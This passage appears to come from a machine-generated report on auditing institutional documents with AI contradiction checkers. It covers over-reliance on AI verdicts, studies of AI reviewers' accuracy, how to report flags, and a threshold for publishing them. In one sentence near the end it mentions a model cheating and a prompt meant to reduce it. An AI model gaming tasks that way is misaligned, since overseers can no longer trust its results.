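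As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. An auditor should therefore test adjudicators again after they have gained some experience. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which asking people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. None of this work tested experts judging contradictions in institutional documents, but the task is similar enough to suggest showing adjudicators the two passages first and the AI's verdict later, if at all.

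*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) offers limited evidence of how flags affect tired or hurried reviewers. In its experiment with AI-generated video advertisements, one reviewer working without AI flags marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20. The median time per review fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With the flags visible, the same person marked 61% of scenes in the first batch and 59% in the last. The flags may have kept the reviewer attentive or led the reviewer to accept false alarms. The rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure whether the marks were correct.

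The reviewers in that study accepted 90% of the AI's findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about a product's shape, colour, logo or markings.

Another danger is that several people who read the same AI critique will give similar verdicts. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny test in which four people rated a paper based on one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test on one paper is weak evidence, but the result supports withholding draft verdicts from adjudicators.

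*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) lists questions that still need study, including whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial to test this. Fifty students will first complete a review alone, then either receive AI feedback or continue unaided for the same amount of time. The researchers will count false concerns and harmful changes of judgement as well as the major problems found.

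### Liked, believed and right

People can like an AI's comments without acting on them, and they can act on comments that are wrong. Many of the ICML authors who found PAT helpful did not find its feedback mostly grounded in fact. Finding out how often such comments are right requires checking each one against the paper.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 86.2% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2 correct, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each paper's best human reviewer, as chosen by the scientists, averaged 92.3%, and the worst averaged 79.1%.

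Correct criticisms from the AI reviewers were significant more often than those from the best human reviewers. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, which may have helped by making them choose their strongest ones. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, so even expert judgments are not fully reliable.

The table shows what each study measured. A dash means that it did not measure that outcome.

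| Study | Liked | Believed or acted on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 53.9% found the AI reviews useful | 13.8% of committee members reported a changed view | 64% of planted weaknesses found; false flags not measured |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Raters preferred 89 of 100 revised reviews | 26.6% of reviews changed, against 9.4% without feedback | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Average usefulness of 4.24 out of 7 | 56.9% said they had revised | – |
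| *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* | – | Reviewers accepted 61% or 90% of findings, depending on the kind | – |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | – | – | 82% to 86% of AI criticisms correct |
| Jain and colleagues | – | Over-reliance when people saw the AI's verdict | 91.3% accuracy when the AI and people with evidence shared the work |

Of these studies, only the experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how people's trust changed with the AI's correctness. An auditor needs that information most, because users can be satisfied and accept most flags even when many of the flags they accept are false.

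### Reporting a contradiction to an institution

A good report of a flag lets the institution check it quickly. The paper by Thakkar and colleagues on the ICLR trial contains a real example of something to flag, a small contradiction about how many reviews went without feedback.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| First passage | "Less than 8% of the selected reviews did not receive feedback" |
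| Second passage | The researchers selected 22,467 reviews and posted feedback on 18,946 |
| Calculation | 22,467 − 18,946 = 3,521, and 3,521 / 22,467 ≈ 15.7% |
| Possible explanation | 3,521 is 7.9% of all 44,831 reviews, including the control group, so someone may have used the wrong total |
| Importance | Low, because the main result survives even if nobody updated any of the 3,521 reviews |

The table shows both passages and the arithmetic, so a reader doesn't have to trust the checker. It also gives an innocent explanation and keeps the size of the error separate from its importance. Before sending such a report, the auditor should look for a later version of the document. Thakkar and colleagues have since published the study in a journal, where the sentence may differ.

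The auditor should also state how confident they are and how often similar flags have been wrong. "In our test, people confirmed 45 of 60 flags about percentages" is more useful than "high confidence", because the reader can see where the figure comes from. If error rates differ much between kinds of flag, the auditor should report them separately. Jain and colleagues' results suggest withholding the AI's confidence from the people who judge the flags, but the institution and the public should see the measured error rates with the findings.

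The institution then needs time to reply before publication, since it may know of an innocent explanation that the document omits. The auditor should set a deadline in advance, perhaps two weeks for an ordinary report, so that the institution can't prevent publication by staying silent. The final report should include the reply and show which flags it answers. Anthropic's published reply to Claude's review of the Opus 4.8 system card, for example, addressed only one of the three points.

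Some false flags will still get through, so the auditor needs a public list of errata. The auditor can replace each false flag with a dated notice that the flag was wrong, and send the correction to everyone who received the original report. The German Psychological Society wanted false reports removed entirely, which would protect authors from readers who see only the accusation but would also hide the checker's mistakes.

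The auditor should not infer a motive from the contradiction alone. The wrong percentage in the ICLR paper could easily be a slip, and it does not strengthen the study's findings. Even an error that favors an institution may be accidental. If the auditor has separate evidence of deception, such as an internal message, that evidence needs its own investigation.

### False accusations and silence

Deciding whether to publish a flag means weighing the harm of a false accusation against the cost of leaving a real contradiction uncorrected. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, H the harm of publishing a false one, and S the cost of staying silent about a real one. Publishing is better on average if the expected cost of silence is greater than the expected harm:

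pS > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (H + S)

If a false accusation is four times as harmful as silence, a flag should have at least an 80% chance of being right. In the earlier example with 400 claims, the checker's precision was 35%, rising to 71% after an independent second check. Both figures are below 80%, so neither would justify publishing its flags without human review.

A private message does much less harm if it is wrong. If H is only a tenth of S, the threshold falls to about 9%, so it can be worth asking an institution about a flag that is probably false. But too many such questions would waste the institution's time, and it might stop answering.

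Privacy can also make flags easier to ignore. The statcheck developers' letters to authors led to no documented corrections. Authors responded much better to *Anaesthesia*, but that journal was deciding whether to publish their work. An outside auditor can get some of the same influence by writing privately and saying when it will publish its findings. The date should be earlier if people may be relying on the claim for safety. For instance, Anthropic's mistaken figure for how far a prompt reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4 made the model look easier to steer than it was.

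Giving the institution control over publication would go too far. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes how the *American Economic Review* rejected a comment by the economists Hirano and Toda on a published paper. The criticised authors had recommended rejection, and some of the three independent referees had dismissed the problem as semantic. The essay calls the comment correct. Even if the referees had good reasons, the criticised authors had an obvious conflict of interest. They should have been able to reply alongside the comment, so that readers could compare the two, but not to advise on whether to publish it.
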